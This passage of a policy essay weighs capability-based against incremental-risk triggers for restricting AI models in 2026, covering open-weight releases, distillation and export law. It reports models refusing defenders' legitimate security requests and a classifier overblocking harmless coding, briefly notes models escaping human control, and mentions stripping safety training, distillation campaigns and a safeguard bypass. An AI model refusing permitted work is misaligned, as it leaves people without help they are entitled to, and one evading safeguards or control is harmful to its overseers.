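| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

A capability trigger set at 85% on this test would have caught the version that kept the material but not the released one, while a trigger at 80% would have caught both. Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, but K3.1 Pro still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Much of the skill at exploiting software probably comes with general programming skill, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model just behind Claude Opus 5.5 on one test of coding agents. A developer can remove such material to get a model under a threshold it would otherwise slightly exceed, but to get far below a threshold, it would probably have to give up abilities that customers want.

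Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. This is close to an incremental-risk standard, with other open-weight models as the baseline. Moonshot reports that, on a test it designed, the version without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek's model by about five points, while the released version trails it by about the same amount. If these figures are right, the cuts kept the model from exceeding the baseline.

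Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, including on cyberattack material, so officials would need to test the model after such training. If a few days of it restored the missing ten points or so, Moonshot would have lowered the model's test score without making it much safer.

Z.ai instead announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay doesn't change a model's score, so it would not have stopped a capability trigger from catching GLM-5.3. It could help under an incremental-risk trigger if defenders used the time to repair the flaws the model can find.

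### The dispute over open-weight models in July 2026

A capability trigger that ignores how developers distribute a model applies to both open-weight and hosted models. According to Masnick (2026), in a sharply critical opinion piece titled *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, the Trump administration was considering in July 2026 whether to ban or limit open-weight models, mainly because of concern about Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Nvidia, whose chips run both kinds of model, organised an open letter defending open-weight models. The signatories argued that open weights create competition among developers and cloud companies and let customers keep control of their data. OpenAI and Google signed some days later. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign, though it said it opposed a ban.

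Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a different reason for acting against foreign models. He threatened sanctions on companies that had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, and he described this practice, called distillation, as theft. That reason fits neither trigger, because it concerns how a developer made a model rather than what the model can do or how much risk it adds. Masnick doubted that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, which had been on the market for only a few weeks.

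Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the administration had "debated a ban and declined it". By then, GLM-5.3 had reopened the argument. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to its launch by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art. Safeguards were also a concern. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks.

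The effect of a capability trigger on these models would have depended on its level. A low one would have covered practically every open-weight model in general use. One set at Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits would not have covered Kimi K3, which is much weaker. The United States could not have stopped Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing weights in any case, but it could have forbidden American companies to use or host them.

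The choice of trigger would affect American developers of open-weight models more directly. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December. By Raschka's figures, Ergo has an overall score of 323, a level Fable 5 had reached on its release in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, had been free to download for almost four weeks when Ergo came out. A capability trigger set at Fable 5's overall level would have caught Ergo. Under an incremental-risk trigger, Kimi K3.1 Pro would already have been in the baseline, and officials could have restricted Ergo only by showing that it was better than the baseline at something dangerous, which can't be determined from an overall score.

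## The argument that a released capability cannot be recalled

If testers discovered in January that Ergo could help with an attack no earlier model had made possible, Amazon could stop offering the weights but could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. Hoefer rests the case for a capability trigger on this difficulty: "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

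1. Once a capability has spread beyond a government's reach, nobody can take it back.
2. Proof that the capability was net-new comes late, often after the model's release.
3. Releasing a dangerous model by mistake costs more than restricting a harmless one by mistake.

A government that accepts all three should restrict a model as soon as it finds the sensitive capability, without waiting to learn what other tools can do.

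*Metis AI* (2026) summarises the theory of the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who likened an irreversible decision under uncertainty to exercising a financial option. Whoever commits now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Because that chance has value, committing should require more than a favourable expected outcome. A government can lift its restrictions on a model if later evidence is reassuring, but neither the government nor the developer can recall the model's weights once they are published.

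The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. This is more serious when releases are irreversible, because a government that notices the accumulated risk too late cannot recall the open-weight models already released. A capability trigger set at a fixed level would stop further increases at that level, at least among developers within the government's reach.

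### What a government can take back

The premise that a released capability cannot be recalled is almost entirely true of open-weight models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells developers to suspend a release if the model crosses a red line. If they discover the problem after release, it can recommend only "ecosystem-level responses", which would include repairing vulnerable software. Others may also remove the developer's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

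Hosted models differ because their developer can withdraw access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies the "irreversibility dilemma" only to models whose weights people can download. In June 2026, Anthropic took both its models offline within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, and after that evening nobody could use Fable 5 to look for flaws in a new target.

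However, withdrawing a model does not take back what people have already obtained from it. An attacker who obtained a working exploit on 10 June still had it on 13 June. Attacks can also happen faster than officials can respond. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used models weaker than Fable 5 and went from first access to bulk data theft at one software company within hours.

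A developer can easily withdraw a hosted model from the public as a whole, but keeping it from a determined customer while it remains on sale is much harder. In May, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to its models, and the operator was back within days.

### Copying and theft

Distillation also complicates the reply that hosted access is reversible. A company that trains a copy on a hosted model's outputs controls that copy, and if it publishes the weights, the copy is as permanent as any other open-weight model.

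In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. By September, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. At that peak rate, a company could have collected almost nine million exchanges with Fable 5 in the three days before the order, compared with the 3.4 million that Anthropic attributed in February to Moonshot's whole campaign.

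Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. If Anthropic's finding is right, classifiers that block hacking requests give only partial protection against copying, and a few days of public access could have lasting effects. The attributions and experiments are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls.

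Its evidence also shows that copying has limits. Researchers at Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were never on general sale. Although the copying went on for much of 2026, the best open-weight model in October was still six to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking. Hosted access is less reversible than it looks because others can distil the model, but a copy takes time to make and may be worse than the original.

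Someone who stole the weights would have a complete copy, and closing the hosted service would not affect it. But the weights sit on the developer's servers whether or not the public can buy access, so restricting release does little to prevent theft. It may help slightly by reducing the number of data centres that hold the weights, since Anthropic also sells Fable 5 through three large cloud companies. Tighter security would help more, and a government could require it without keeping the model off the market.

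### The reported access by a China-linked group

Worry about copying may have contributed to the June order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a report for Semafor, cited one unnamed person who said that suspected China-linked access to Mythos had helped prompt the order. Albergotti could not establish which group was involved, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised the matter and that it prohibits use of its products from within China.

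Later reports described a more specific concern. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites two anonymous White House officials who spoke to the Washington Post. They said Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then added 50 more without promptly telling the government. While checking the additions, officials found a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links with China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, identifies the company and reports that Anthropic revoked its access as soon as the White House asked, days before the order. SK Telecom denies any ties to China. It employs seven people there, and the suspicion mainly concerned its parent group's Chinese investments.

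These reports may concern the same suspicion as Albergotti's or a separate one, and none establishes that anyone in China used Mythos. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers such access possible but unlikely to have been a main reason for the order. In the letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, the House members also asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk.

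If a hostile group had access, the government could not retrieve whatever the group had learned or copied, so it made sense to stop further use quickly. But the SK Telecom episode suggests that officials already had a narrower remedy for a known customer. They asked Anthropic to remove one organisation, and Anthropic did so without an order and without cutting off anyone else.

### How late the proof comes

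The premise that proof comes late holds for proving that a capability is new, since even partial comparisons have taken CAISI and its British counterpart one to three weeks. Proving that a capability is not new can be much faster. On the evening of the order, Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 matched what the bypass had produced.

Developers can also make the comparison before they do anything irreversible. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that these versions scored below OpenAI's hosted model o3 on average. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that, on one set of practical biology questions, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open-weight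 models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

Even so, OpenAI's researchers concluded only that the release "may contribute net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. Early testing had reduced the uncertainty but not removed it. A government would have had to allow the release if it required proof of danger before acting, or block it if it required proof of safety. Neither rule makes much use of the evidence OpenAI had gathered. It would be better to estimate how likely the capability is to be new and act on that estimate.

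### What a mistaken restriction costs

A government that lifts a restriction cannot undo everything that happened while it was in force. The open letter from security experts, quoted in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026), complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Suppose a hospital's security team would have used Mythos 5 to find and fix a serious flaw in the third week of June. If criminals found the flaw first with another tool and stole patient records, those records would be as impossible to recall as published model weights.

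The loss of confidence in American models may also outlast the order. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as a warning against relying on them. A British member of parliament noted that the country's hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. The Cairo Review expects discretionary control by Washington to make open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. If this happens, a restriction meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would push users towards models that no government can withdraw.

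For biological weapons, wrongly releasing a model still plausibly does far more harm than wrongly withholding one, because a pandemic could kill millions of people and human bodies can't be patched like software. The case is weaker for hacking, where the same model that helps some people exploit flaws helps others repair them.

### A decision table

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose officials have found a sensitive capability and testers have begun to compare the model with other tools. Let p be the probability that the capability is net-new, and H the harm if it is net-new and the model stays available. Let s be the share of H that officials could still avoid if they waited for the test result before acting, and C the loss from restricting the model until then, including the loss to defenders.

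Assume that an early restriction prevents all of H, and that officials end up with the right policy once the comparison is finished. The two courses then differ only in the meantime. Restricting at once costs C for certain, while waiting risks the part of the harm that has become unavoidable. Acting at once is therefore better if

p × (1 − s) × H > C

The figures below are invented, with harm and costs in millions of dollars. The comparison takes three weeks except in the fifth case.

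| Case | p | H | s | Expected harm from waiting | C | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | 20% | 1,000 | 0% | 200 | 50 | Act at once |
| Hosted release | 20% | 1,000 | 90% | 20 | 50 | Wait |
| Hosted release, with rivals copying the outputs | 20% | 1,000 | 60% | 80 | 50 | Act at once |
| Open-weight release, after a quick test finds a similar ability elsewhere | 2% | 1,000 | 0% | 20 | 50 | Wait |
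| Open-weight release, with a six-month comparison | 20% | 1,000 | 0% | 200 | 430 | Wait |
| Hosted release, with a small chance of a catastrophe | 1% | 100,000 | 90% | 100 | 50 | Act at once |

If the potential harm is $1 billion and the comparison takes three weeks, officials should stop an open-weight release when they see more than a 5% chance that the capability is new. For a hosted model without copying, the threshold is 50%. Copying lowers it to 12.5% in the third case.

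In the six-month case, contrary to the usual reasoning about late proof, a slow comparison does not necessarily strengthen the argument for acting at once, because it also prolongs the restriction. With open weights, none of the harm was avoidable after release anyway, so a longer comparison only adds cost. With a hosted model, delay also gives attackers and copiers more time, so the share of harm that can still be avoided (s) falls as the cost of the restriction (C) rises, and the argument for acting at once could become stronger or weaker. For both kinds of model, restriction during the tests is easier to justify if the agency can test quickly.

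These results assume that officials lift the restriction if the capability turns out not to be new. Under a pure capability trigger, they would keep it. At the rate in the table, a year's restriction would cost nearly $870 million, and it would prevent no harm if adversaries already had the same ability from tools that nobody could withdraw. The calculation also assumes that the restriction works, but it would not work on a foreign developer that ignored it.

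### Whether the argument would restrict every new model

In the table's last case, a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is enough to justify restricting a hosted model. Nobody can rule out a 1% chance for most new frontier models, and if the assumed catastrophe is larger, an even smaller chance is enough. Used this way, the argument would justify holding back almost any model. Anthropic had made much the same complaint about the standard behind the June order.

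Officials can limit the argument by setting a high threshold, as the official who spoke to Axios did by exempting models below Mythos's level. This is reasonable because H is unlikely to be large for a model that can barely write an exploit, whether or not its ability is new. But the threshold does not follow from the premises. A capability just below it would be equally hard to recall, so officials need other evidence about where serious harm begins.

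The other limit is time. Restricting a model for three weeks is much less burdensome than banning it, and the June controls lasted 18 days. Lutnick began to ease them after two weeks, writing that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026).

Even short restrictions burden developers if officials impose them on every release. A developer that releases a new model every three months and waits three weeks each time loses almost a quarter of the time that each model would have been its newest product. Lutnick's order also had no end date when he issued it, so Anthropic could not know that it would be short. An automatic expiry date would solve that problem for hosted models, which officials could still withdraw later. But if a restriction on an open-weight model expired before testing was finished, the developer could release the weights, which is what the restriction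 was meant to delay.

Even with both limits, the argument supports restricting a model only while nobody knows whether its capability is new. If a comparison then finds the same capability in a model that anyone can download, it has already spread, and by the argument's first premise the government cannot take it back. Officials would need another reason to keep the restriction. They could argue that the new model makes the attack cheaper, more reliable or usable by more people, but each of these is a claim about what the model adds to existing tools.

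## The argument that restricting what is already available achieves little

If an adversary can get the same help from another tool, withholding one model leaves that adversary as dangerous as before. The restriction still deprives defenders and ordinary users of the model, and the developer of income. Supporters of an incremental-risk trigger conclude that a government should restrict a model only if it gives adversaries something they can't get elsewhere.

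The earlier formula makes the argument more exact. A restriction that works prevents harm equal to R(A with m) − R(A), the difference that model m makes to an adversary who already has the tools A. If the restriction costs society C, in the same units, it is worth imposing only if

R(A with m) − R(A) > C

This formula is an incremental-risk trigger that justifies a restriction when the harm a model adds exceeds the burden of the restriction, so officials should be readier to impose a three-week delay than a ban. It can also justify controlling a model that has no net-new capabilities but adds enough harm by making a known attack cheaper. The formula assumes that the restriction works, but Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical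 goods.

### The open letter of June 2026

Security professionals made the fullest public case for this view in "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", the open letter against the order of 12 June. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it and addressed it to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported over 40 signatories on the evening of Sunday 14 June, and its *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by Tuesday. When 126 people had signed, SC Media found at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives among them.

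The signatories argued that the Mythos models were not unique and that adversaries had substitutes. In their view, the bypass had only enabled secure code review, which people could also do with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, or Kimi K2.7. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (Ortutay, 2026) also reported claims that Chinese models were only months behind and that the Chinese government probably had private capabilities beyond those. Besides the loss to defenders, the signatories complained of market uncertainty and a risk to America's lead in AI.

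They did not oppose all controls. They wanted regulators to work with industry and academia, make rules democratically and impose restrictions only as far as public safety required. They also asked for "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026), after Anthropic had been given 90 minutes.

The claim that China has private models as good as Fable 5 is a guess. If Chinese intelligence does have such a model, withholding Fable 5 does little to hinder it, but may still hinder criminal gangs, which cannot use the Chinese model.

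The letter is also more convincing about Fable 5 than about Mythos 5, although the signatories wanted the controls on both lifted. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 had alarmed officials because it could write a "proof of concept", code demonstrating that someone can exploit a flaw. Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn such code into a fully autonomous attack. That is a good defence of Fable 5, but it gives officials a reason to control Mythos 5 under an incremental-risk trigger. Stamos may have overstated the gap between the Mythos models and others, since GPT-5.5 also completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, though less often than the newer version of Mythos Preview.

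Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, opposed the order but also attacked the letter. In *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, he complained that many of the signatories had argued the exact opposite nine weeks earlier, "and for money". A change of position does not make the letter's comparison wrong, but it is a reason to give the number of signatures less weight. Another reason is that hardly any of the signatories had read Amazon's report.

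### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security company Embroidery, objected that the letter's statements "contradict each other", SC Media reported. Calling the models nothing special is at least in tension with complaining that defenders have lost their best tools. If Kimi K2.7 can replace Fable 5 for a criminal, it should also be able to replace it for a hospital's security team. The restriction would then prevent little harm, but it would also hinder defenders little.

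Defenders do switch to open models when they have to. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Hugging Face, which hosts open models, turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after closed models failed to help it respond to an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI. The newsletter's own team had a similar experience when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests. These refusals came from safeguards rather than state control, but they left defenders in much the same position as state control would.

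Opponents of a restriction therefore need to explain why defenders find it harder to switch, or lose more by switching, to show that it does more harm than good. Edgard Capdevielle, the chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders have to follow policies and attackers don't. A bank that forbids its staff to use Chinese models cannot replace Fable 5 with Kimi K2.7, while a criminal can. Defenders also have to find nearly every serious flaw in their systems, whereas an attacker may need only one, so a slightly better model could be worth more to the defender.

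Restrictions may also hurt defenders in the longer term. Security experts told Axios that developers who fear punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on. Moussouris thought any fix for the bypass would make the model less useful to them. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic's new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often, which gives some support to this worry.

These losses were smaller for Mythos 5 because, as Korman pointed out, defenders outside Project Glasswing could not use its cyber capabilities anyway. The loss to the programme's members was still not trivial.

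### Substitutes that are slower, dearer or less reliable

A capability may count as already available even though existing tools succeed only occasionally. On AISI's simulated corporate network, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 60% of attempts and Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, in 10%, although each made only ten attempts. If those rates held, an attacker would need three attempts with Mythos Preview and 22 with Kimi K3 to have a 90% chance of at least one success. The 19 extra attempts would require only time and money in a simulation without defenders, but on a real network any of them could alert the security team, which might stop the attacker before one succeeded.

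This objection refutes the claim that a restriction achieves nothing if another tool can do the same task. It is compatible with an incremental-risk trigger, as long as the baseline includes the speed, reliability and cost of existing tools.

### Harms that grow with the number of users

The argument about substitutes concerns adversaries who look for a useful tool and need only one, but many harms from AI involve no adversary. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and damage to users' mental health, all of which are likely to increase as more people use risky models.

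For example, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and causes one serious injury a year for every million of them. Another company releases an equally risky chatbot, which draws 30 million users from the first and 20 million people who are new to chatbots. The number of injuries rises from 100 to 120 a year. The second company could truthfully say that its product is no more dangerous than one already on sale, but its release would still have added 20 injuries a year.

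The same is true of models that might escape human control. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping, a second could double the probability of an escape, and escaped models might make each other more dangerous. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to measure marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than when it creates a new one, such as AI systems going rogue.

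A better baseline does not answer this objection, because Hoefer's trigger covers only what an adversary could do, not accidents. A government that wants to prevent accidents needs another rule. If officials instead widened R to include accidents, the trigger would count the 20 extra injuries, but a developer could no longer defend a model just by pointing to an equally capable rival.

### Ten steps of one point

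An incremental-risk trigger can also miss a large increase in risk that arrives gradually. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and officials restrict a model only if it raises that rate by at least two percentage points. Ten models are then released one after another, and each adds one point and becomes part of the baseline for the next. After the tenth, the attack succeeds 12% of the time, but no model has met the trigger. A developer could do this deliberately by splitting one ten-point improvement into ten updates.

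*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry, and it treats how to keep this accumulation visible as an unsolved problem. It also mentions a European transport rule that a new system must not introduce more risk than the existing state of the art. Like an incremental-risk trigger, that rule compares new with old, but it allows no increase. New trains also usually replace old ones, whereas a new AI model adds to the tools already in circulation.

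Officials may have been right to allow all ten models despite the ten-point rise, if restricting each one would have done more harm than the extra point it added. But a threshold is too high if it allows a model that would do more harm than restricting it would. Officials might set such a threshold because they cannot measure smaller changes. This is a realistic problem, since the two government scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench differed by more than two points. Officials may be able to detect the total rise but none of the ten steps.

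A different baseline would solve much of the problem. If officials measured every model against the original 2%, the second release would meet the trigger. If all ten were domestic hosted models, officials would get the same result without tying the baseline to a fixed date, as long as it left out tools that the government could withdraw. Open-weight models are harder because each release permanently improves what adversaries have, so officials would need to limit the total increase as well as each step.

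### How company standards could fall together

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with their own AI safety policies in October 2025 already referred in them, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. On this basis, a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but the company broadened the clause in October 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published policies with some version of the idea in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

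A company that relies on such a clause has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well its safeguards work, and whether weakening the company's own safeguards would increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have the information to do this. Competitive pressure could also bias the judgment, since a company that rates a rival's safeguards as poor can save money by weakening its own.

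Even accurate judgements could lower standards. If every company compares itself with its competitors, the least responsible one sets the standard for all of them. Standards could fall suddenly after one company defects, or gradually as each makes a reduction that looks small on its own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

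OpenAI's policy contains a partial answer. Before weakening its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival, but this condition is weak by itself. If the rival blocked 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 95% to 11% and still meet it. The protection therefore depends on how strictly the company applies the other conditions.

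*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies, marked Google DeepMind down after the company revised its framework to formally allow comparisons with competitors as a justification for deployment. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not make a model acceptably safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

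This argument differs from the one about substitutes. Anthropic worries that it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry if it paused, whatever attackers could get elsewhere. Its critics worry that if it doesn't keep its promises, nobody will. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

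Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, shared the concern that other companies would use the policy change as an excuse. But they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have avoided a pause by arguing that its marginal risk was small, so it had an incentive to argue this even when it wasn't true. They also thought a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

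In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called for an end to "the backsliding on pause commitments". This is evidence that companies have weakened their promises, but not that they have weakened their safeguards. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections in February, and Anthropic's policy says the situation the company fears "has not yet arisen". The decline that Williams and colleagues predicted is plausible, but so far companies have mainly changed their policies to allow it.

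A government applying an incremental-risk trigger at home can avoid this problem because, unlike a company, it can require all domestic developers to keep their safeguards. It therefore has no reason to accept one developer's weak safeguards as a justification for another's, and can leave domestic developers' hosted models out of the baseline.

### The case against marginal risk altogether

Some critics consider marginal risk little more than an excuse for building dangerous systems. A virology laboratory so careless that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic would not become acceptable just because its director found another laboratory that was equally careless. People don't normally excuse risks to others' lives just because someone else is taking them too, and these critics see no reason to treat AI developers differently.

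The example is powerful, but a correct calculation of marginal risk also counts against the second laboratory. Adding it raises the monthly chance of starting a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, so it adds almost as much risk as the first. Comparing the two laboratories' risks instead of adding them would miss this increase. Misuse can be different, because an attacker who already has one adequate tool may gain nothing from another.

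The critics also argue that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the danger cannot be negligible, because a third or a tenth of a disastrous risk is still unacceptable. One reply is that a developer may add much less than its equal share. For example, if each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10% chance of being safe, the probability of catastrophe is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

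The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but it strengthens the critics' larger point, because each of the three can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by less than three points, although stopping together would remove all 89. Another reply is that safety-minded developers justify their work by the belief that their participation improves the chances of a good outcome, much as Anthropic argues in its policy, rather than by claiming to add little risk. That may be true of a particular company, but officials cannot test a claim about a company's influence by comparing models.

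### When governments cite each other's releases

Governments face the same difficulty with one another, and none of them can impose a rule on the rest. In an invented example, two countries can each release a dangerous model. A release by either one causes 100 units of harm to each country, and a second release adds no further harm. A country gains 30 units from releasing its own model. The results for each country are:

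| What the two countries do | Result for country A | Result for country B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither releases | 0 | 0 |
| Only A releases | −70 | −100 |
| Only B releases | −100 | −70 |
| Both release | −70 | −70 |

If neither country has released its model, an incremental-risk trigger restricts both models, because the first release would add 100 units of harm. But if A releases its model by mistake, releasing B's would add no further harm, so the trigger no longer restricts it. Each country can then cite the other's model indefinitely to justify keeping its own available, even though both would be better off if they withdrew their models together.

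The problem is worse if officials include in the baseline models that they only expect other countries to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies reasoning this way could each act recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. The same could happen between governments, even if no country had acted recklessly first. Officials can prevent this by counting only existing tools in the baseline.

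Once a foreign model exists, changing the baseline no longer helps. If B left A's model out of the baseline, it would restrict its own model and still bear the full 100 units of harm, without the 30 units of benefit. The objection therefore applies to the incremental-risk trigger itself, whichever baseline it uses. The trigger correctly measures what one country achieves by acting alone, but it does not account for the chance that one country's restraint might persuade the other to follow. A capability trigger would keep B's model under control, leaving room for a joint withdrawal, but unless A agreed, B would give up the benefit without reducing the harm.

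How much this matters depends on whether the countries can still reverse their decisions. If A's model is hosted, A could withdraw it under an agreement, and B may have good reason to hold back its own model while they negotiate. If a developer in A has already published the weights, no agreement can take the model away from adversaries, and B gains little by restricting an equivalent one.

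## How technology controls have treated what others already have

Governments restricted exports of machine tools, chemicals and software long before AI models, and buyers could often get the same products from another country. According to a National Academies history, American officials recognised after the Second World War that controls would not work if only the United States applied them and the goods were "freely available from other sources". In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up a coordinating committee, COCOM, so that its members would embargo the same goods.

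The export law of 1979 kept this approach. In the act, as printed in the U.S. Code, Congress called foreign supply to controlled countries a "fundamental concern" and wanted officials to eliminate it, by negotiation where possible. It wanted them to try this before treating a foreign substitute as a reason to give up the control.

### Foreign substitutes in current US export law

In the statement of policy of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (*Title 50*, U.S. Code), Congress declared that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective in keeping people from getting them. It wanted officials to use such controls only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. This policy discourages controls on widely available items but does not forbid them, and a Commerce Secretary could name a specific security interest for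 almost any frontier model.

Other parts of the statement could support either trigger. Congress allowed controls on items that would make a "significant contribution" to another country's military potential, which suggests asking what the item adds to what that country already has. It also wanted controls to focus on core technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat", which sounds more like a capability trigger. Officials may use the act's powers only to further all ten of its objectives, so they cannot ignore the one about foreign sources, but the objectives are broad enough to leave them plenty of room for judgement.

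The act also requires a procedure. Under section 4813, which the U.S. Code's *Additional authorities* sets out, the Secretary must have a process for assessing whether foreign substitutes make a control ineffective. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, already had one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions:

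- The item is available in fact, meaning that the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- It comes from a source outside US jurisdiction.
- There is enough of it to defeat the purpose of the control. For a hostile country, this means enough to meet its military needs.
- Its quality is comparable in function, technical approach, performance and any other respect that matters to the control.

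An exporter can start an assessment by submitting evidence such as manufacturers' catalogues, photographs or eyewitness depositions, and the Secretary then has four months to decide. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary removes the national security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse it. The President can override the finding, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to end the foreign supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments* describes the aim as reducing the licensing burden where controls no longer work.

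Under this system, officials usually control an item because of what it can do, then remove the control if exporters show that foreign substitutes have made it pointless. An incremental-risk trigger requires officials to compare an item with its substitutes before imposing a control, but here the comparison comes afterward and the exporter has to ask for it.

The conditions also avoid some of the difficulties with baselines. American products never count as substitutes, so two American companies cannot each escape control by pointing to the other's product. A licence won this way covers only the quantity in the claim, and BIS may not keep approving small amounts until the total is enough to defeat the control.

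Under these conditions, Anthropic could not have relied on GPT-5.5 in June 2026, because OpenAI is American, but it could have cited Kimi K2.7. Quantity hardly matters for software that anyone can copy or that one company can serve to many users, so the dispute would have been about quality. Kimi K2.7 matched what the reported bypass had gotten Fable 5 to do, but Anthropic had not shown that Kimi matched Mythos 5. BIS would also have struggled to define comparable quality, because it is supposed to use the characteristics in its control list, which had no entry for either model.

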